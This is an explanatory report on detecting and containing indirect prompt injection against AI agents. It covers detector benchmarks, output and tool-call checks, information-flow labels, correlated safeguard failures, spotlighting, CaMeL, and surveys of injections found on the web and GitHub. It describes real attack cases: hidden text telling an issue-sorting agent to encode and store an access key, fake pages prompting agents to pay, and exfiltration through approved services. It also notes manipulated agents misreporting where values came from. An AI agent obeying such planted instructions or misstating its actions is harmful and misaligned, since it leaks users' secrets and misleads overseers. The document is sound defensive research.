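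Injected text is hardest to detect in documents that normally contain instructions. A contract tells people what they must do and which clauses override others, so it uses much of the same vocabulary as an attack. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven detectors on contracts to which the researchers had added unauthorized instructions for an AI reviewer. Some detectors flagged nearly every contract and others almost none. No detector was clearly better than a simple list of patterns. The Horizon-Labs detector ranked the altered contracts highest most often, but it was reacting largely to the presence of an edit, hostile or not.

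Knowing what the user asked for should help a classifier, because the same sentence can be part of the task in one conversation and an intrusion in another. Liu gave the user's request to the two large-model judges. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, they detected 54 to 78 percent of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best small detectors did. Liu also gave the request to Sheltron, a small classifier that accepts it as an extra input. Sheltron's false positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4 to 70 percent, perhaps because its developers had not trained it for this use.

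### The case for using classifiers anyway

All these tests used fixed attacks, and defenses fare far worse when attackers adapt to them. Fomin reports that Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defenses this way in 2025. Meta also warns that attackers may develop ways around Prompt Guard. A company therefore cannot rely on a detector to keep hostile text away from a model with dangerous powers.

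A detector can still be worth having because most of its benefits do not depend on stopping every attacker. For example, it removes common attacks at very low cost. The hosting company Groq lists the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M, at $0.04 per million tokens, so scanning a million documents of 500 tokens each costs about $20. Prompt Guard 2 would have stopped more than half of the published attacks in Liu's agent tests while flagging few or no harmless outputs. It may therefore be enough to stop an attacker who only copies a known text.

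Detectors also produce evidence that is useful even when an attack fails. An alert can record the hostile text, its source and when it arrived, so investigators can look for other messages from the same sender and check what the model did afterwards. If a detector had flagged the suspicious issue of January 28, Cline's staff would have had reason to examine the bot 12 days before they removed it. Microsoft connects Prompt Shields to Defender for Cloud, its security monitoring service, so a company's security team can see these alerts alongside others.

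Developers can update a detector much faster than they can retrain the model it protects. They can add a fixed pattern within minutes of seeing a new attack, and retraining a small classifier takes little work. Microsoft says it regularly adds defenses to Prompt Shields as new types of attack appear. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), Microsoft's email filter also now treats messages with injected instructions as phishing and blocks them before they reach a mailbox, so Copilot cannot retrieve them from there.

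False alarms do less damage if the response depends on how confident the detector is. The shop could block reviews with very high scores and hold doubtful ones for a person to check. It could also run a small model on everything and send only the flagged texts to a slower judge. In the earlier example, the judge would receive 10,094 documents instead of a million. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, about 100 false alarms would remain instead of 9,999. This estimate is optimistic because a text that confuses the small model is more likely to confuse the judge too. The judge would also miss some of the 95 real attacks, and an attacker could try to manipulate it. Checks on what the application's model writes and does can catch some of the attacks that get through.

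Before buying or installing a detector, a company can estimate its false positive rate by running it on a few weeks of the company's own harmless text, which requires no attacks and very little labeling. Liu found that detectors with many false positives on one of two agent benchmarks tended to have many on the other, whereas success at catching attacks carried over poorly. Meta advises developers to train Prompt Guard further on text from their own application, which it says improves accuracy and reduces false positives. Changing the format of the text can also reduce them. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only their contents, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20 to 7 percent, and it caught almost as many attacks as before.

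## Checking what the model writes and does

To steal data, an attack that evades an input detector must still send the data out in a reply or a request, and to delete data, it must use a tool. Developers can check these replies, requests and tool calls too. By then their software has more evidence than an input detector does, because it can record what the user asked for, which documents the model has read, and what the model is about to do.

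### Filters on the model's output

An output filter checks the model's text before a person, browser or other program receives it. Some filters search for private data, such as card numbers and secret keys. Others check web addresses, as Salesforce's Trusted URLs does. Google listed "suspicious URL redaction" among its defenses in 2025, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025).

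A filter can also search each outgoing address for text copied from the private documents in the prompt. In EchoLeak, this might have exposed the theft even though the address belonged to an approved Microsoft service. But the search works only if the model copies the data unchanged, and attackers already instruct agents to encode it. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for instructions that AI agents receive but human visitors cannot see. In one attack from July 2026, the attacker used hidden text to tell an issue-sorting agent to encode the project's access key before storing it. GitHub automatically masks secrets in its logs, but it would not have recognized the encoded key.

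Some replies should include private data. A sales employee may need a customer's phone number, for example, so the filter has to check whether the recipient is entitled to see it. A filter on the final reply also runs too late to stop actions the model took earlier in the task, such as the deletions in TicketOracle.

### Comparing tool calls with the request

Before running a tool call, software can check whether the call serves the user's request. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page that told coding agents to buy a $3 license key. That payment would stand out if the user had asked only for help with a program.

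Other manipulations are harder to notice. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that an injected instruction can change which tool a model selects, which values it supplies, or how it interprets the results. A payment to the wrong account still uses the expected tool, so the checker needs the correct account number to detect the error. If the model misreads a result, there may be no suspicious call to detect, as when the job-listing chatbot falsely reported that no jobs existed.

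*Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives its checker more evidence. The checker is a language model that receives the user's request, the risky call, and the origin of each value in the call, with an excerpt from the tool output that supplied it. Its instructions include a warning that agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read while claiming that the value came from the user. A manipulated agent's account of the origins is therefore unreliable, so ordinary software should record them. The checker also reads the excerpts, so an attacker can use them to try to manipulate it too.

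The comparison fails when the attacker wants something the agent is supposed to do anyway. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues and proposed code changes, eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by getting an issue-sorting agent to let a report through, which is part of its job. The comparison also fails if the request itself is forged, as in ShadowPrompt.

### Labels that follow untrusted text

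Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, restricts what software may do with data based on where the data came from. In the online shop, the software could label every product review as untrusted and pass the label on to anything computed from the review. The refund tool would then reject any amount with that label, even if the review looked harmless.

This is straightforward in ordinary programs but difficult with a language model. Once the model has read the review, the review may influence every sentence the model writes afterwards, even if the model copies none of its words. Software that labels all of that later text will block much legitimate work, but labeling only copied text will miss subtler influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, concludes that unsafe behavior can arise "from influence, not content alone".

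The survey describes several ways of handling this, including Fides, which enforces labels for secrecy and trustworthiness while the agent runs, and NeuroTaint, which tries to track influence through both the model and the surrounding software. *Flowsh* (2026) has since brought the approach to the command line with a shell for AI agents that controls information flow. Cline's bot had an ordinary shell, which ran whatever the model wrote.

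| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Recognizable private data and suspicious addresses | Encoded data and actions already taken |
| Comparison with the request | Actions unrelated to the task | Harmful actions that fit the task, and forged requests |
| Labels on untrusted text | Outside influence on a sensitive action | Whether the influence is hostile, and text with the wrong label |

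Wrong labels are a practical danger, because hostile text can sit in a trusted place, as it did in ForcedLeak.

### A summary and an unexpected request

An employee asks an office assistant to summarize the morning's messages about a late delivery. The assistant retrieves three emails from colleagues and one from outside the company. It then sends a request to a web address that appeared only in the outside email.

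The link may be harmless, such as a courier's tracking page that the assistant opened to find the new delivery date. It could also be part of an attack, with text from a colleague's email in its address. Several signals could help an investigator tell which it is.

| Signal | Where it comes from | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked only for a summary | Content of the request | The page has details that belong in the summary |
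| The email contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants | Content of the email | Some senders write helpful notes for assistants |
| The sender has never written to the company before | Mail log | The supplier has changed couriers |
| Nobody at the company has contacted the site before | Network log | Employees visit new sites every day |
| The assistant opened an unrelated contract just before the request | Access log | The search retrieved the wrong document |

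Each signal has a common innocent explanation, but several of those explanations are less likely to apply at once. Suppose, using invented rates, that the assistant performs a million tasks, 100 of which involve an attack. The classifier from the earlier example flags 95 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless items. A rule based on network logs flags any request to an unfamiliar site whose address came only from outside text. This rule flags 90 percent of the attacks and 0.5 percent of the harmless tasks.

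| Alert condition | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the text | 95 | 9,999 | About 0.9% |
| Network rule flags the request | 90 | About 5,000 | About 1.8% |
| Both, if their errors are unrelated | About 86 | About 50 | About 63% |
| Both, if the classifier also flags a fifth of the rule's false alarms | About 86 | About 1,000 | About 8% |

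The last row is more realistic, because courier notices and newsletters often contain both commands and unfamiliar links. Even then, combining the two signals makes a real attack several times easier to find among the alarms than using either signal alone.

The two sources also fail in different ways. An attacker can easily reword an email, but this does not hide the network request that carries the data out. Routing that request through an approved service, as in EchoLeak, hides the unfamiliar destination but leaves the email looking just as suspicious. To combine the evidence, the company needs to mark every log entry with the task that produced it. Otherwise, investigators may not be able to tell which email led to which request.

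No 2026 study appears to have measured how much network or access logs improve a content classifier for prompt injection. The closest evidence comes from Nakibly and Babo, who combined content with provenance, a record of where text came from. Their classifiers kept 13,141 GitHub items that seemed to contain hidden instructions for AI, but manual review confirmed only 17 percent of them.

Many of the other items contained text that GitHub had copied from a project's standard form rather than text written by the person filing the issue. Nakibly and Babo compared each item with past versions of the project's forms and removed 7,890 that consisted entirely of copied text. The classifiers could not have made this correction from the hidden text alone. Of the remaining 5,251 items, 43 percent were genuine and the rest were still wrong. The result also concerns only who wrote the text and does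 not show whether an agent acted on it.

### Why safeguards in series do not simply multiply

A company can also use several safeguards in series, so that an attack has to get past all of them. If one misses 5 percent of attacks and the next misses 2 percent, multiplying the rates suggests that only 0.1 percent get through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

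The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(second misses) × P(first misses, given that the second misses).

The last term equals 5 percent only if the two safeguards' misses are unrelated. It can be much higher if the same unusual wording defeats both.

| Share of the second safeguard's misses that the first also misses | Attacks that pass both, out of 100,000 | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 100 | 0.1% |
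| 50% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 2% |

Research on jailbreaks suggests that such overlap is common. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), an earlier study found that failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs of safeguards it could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 (0 means no relationship). At 0.30, the two safeguards in the example would together miss about 1 percent of attacks, ten times the simple estimate. Most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how difficult each attack was, so the safeguards may mainly have struggled with the same hard cases. The company would still miss those attacks. The study did not cover prompt injection, so its figures are only a rough guide here.

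Safeguards that use similar evidence are especially likely to fail together. *CivicShield* (2026) argues that an attack that gets past one meaning-based layer may also get past the others, though it models this effect and doesn't measure it. EchoLeak is a simple example because Microsoft's filter had the same gap for links and images. Adding a network rule to a classifier should help more than adding a second classifier, since the rule and the classifier have less in common.

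Attackers can also search for a message that passes every safeguard rather than choosing messages at random, and they need only one. Even at a combined miss rate of 0.1 percent, someone who sent 1,000 different messages would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming independent attempts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between attacking each safeguard separately and finding a single prompt that passes all of them. It measures the second risk by testing the prompts developed against each safeguard on all the others.

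Every added safeguard can raise false alarms. If two detectors each flag 1 percent of harmless tasks and either one can block a task, together they can block up to 2 percent of harmless tasks. Blocking only when both agree reduces false alarms, but then an attacker has to fool only one of them. Agreement between detectors is therefore more useful for deciding which alerts to investigate first than for deciding which dangerous actions to allow.

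### Designs that limit what an attack can do

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, is one defense that does not try to recognize attacks. The application changes the appearance of untrusted text, for example by inserting a special character between its words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. In the researchers' tests, spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks from more than 50 percent to less than 2 percent.

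Spotlighting takes little effort to add and is worth using, but it works only if the model follows the instructions. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past it and eleven other defenses by adapting their attacks. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise recommends building limits into the system's design.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, divides the application's work between two models and an interpreter. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The other reads emails and other outside text but cannot call tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the developer's rules before making it.

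For the delivery summary, the program would retrieve the emails and have the second model summarize them. It would have no step for opening a link, and nothing in the outside email could add one, so the protection doesn't depend on recognizing the email as hostile. The same restriction would also stop the assistant from opening a genuine tracking page unless the user had asked for that.

CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo with security guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, according to McHugh and colleagues. That is a modest loss of capability for an assistant that can send money or read confidential files. However, McHugh and colleagues note that information can still leak indirectly through some side channels. An outside email can also still make the summary false, because the second model has to read it.

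Limits built into the system matter most when an attack can return after someone detects it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyzes a scenario in which an instruction lies dormant in memory shared by many agents until a later email activates it. Deleting the email would leave the instruction in place. Matsuoka concludes that filtering prompts cannot close every route, and recommends backups that agents cannot alter and controls outside the model that limit what agents may do. No one has observed the complete attack, but its parts have worked in experiments.

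### What detection has found in the wild

In 2026, several groups searched for injections that people had published. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, checked 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections, or about 10 per million addresses. Website operators had placed about four fifths of these on their own sites. Many were meant to confuse or repel programs that collect web content. The full collection, which includes two other sources, contains 15,387 injections, of which only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts.

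Google scanned several versions of the same web archive and found mostly pranks, promotion, advice to AI assistants, and text meant to keep AI agents away. Injections it considered malicious rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals. It saw few sophisticated attempts to steal data.

Nakibly and Babo's figures are more worrying for software projects, even though attacks were rarer. They found 43 attacks in 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments, about one in 3.3 million. But 24 addressed an agent the project itself ran, and 19 tried to steal secrets. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use for testing, so some of the attackers may have been looking for flaws to report. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online unchanged.

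These are attempts, and the evidence of success comes mostly from laboratory tests.

| Source | Evidence of success | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Models obeyed in up to 3.9% of tests, depending on the page format | None apparent |
| Google | None reported | Makes the Gemini assistant |
| Unit 42 | No confirmed success against working ad-review systems | Its parent company sells detection |
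| Zscaler | 4 of 26 models made a payment in a test environment | Sells detection |
| Nakibly and Babo | One small model obeyed 19% of the attacks when replayed | Work for the security company Radware |

Unit 42 writes that the technique is "being actively weaponized", but its evidence mainly shows intent. Its report describes real pages, including a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts, but gives percentages without the number of pages they are based on. It also lists attempts to get past content moderation as 9.5 percent of cases in the text and 5.5 percent in the chart.

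Zscaler overstates its test results when it says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". Zscaler built the agent itself, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and used no real money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the page requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Zscaler and Unit 42 both list the same fake running-shoe shop, so adding up vendors' findings would count some attacks twice.

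In Khodayari and colleagues' laboratory tests, the way an application prepared text affected how often models obeyed injections. Models obeyed 3.9 percent of injections when software had reduced the page to plain text, compared with 1.1 percent when they received the page's code. The code contains clues that a passage was hidden from human readers, and converting the page to plain text removes them, so the passage looks like the rest of the page. In six of the 5,200 tests, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway, so a warning in the reply does not mean that the attack failed.

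On GitHub, most hidden instructions are in comments that the site never displays. When Nakibly and Babo removed these comments before the models read the text, none of the attacks worked. This fix is simple, but it would disable the hidden notes that 178 projects use to coordinate their own agents.

It would not stop an injection in visible text. Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so their census excludes injections like the one in the title of the January issue on Cline's repository.
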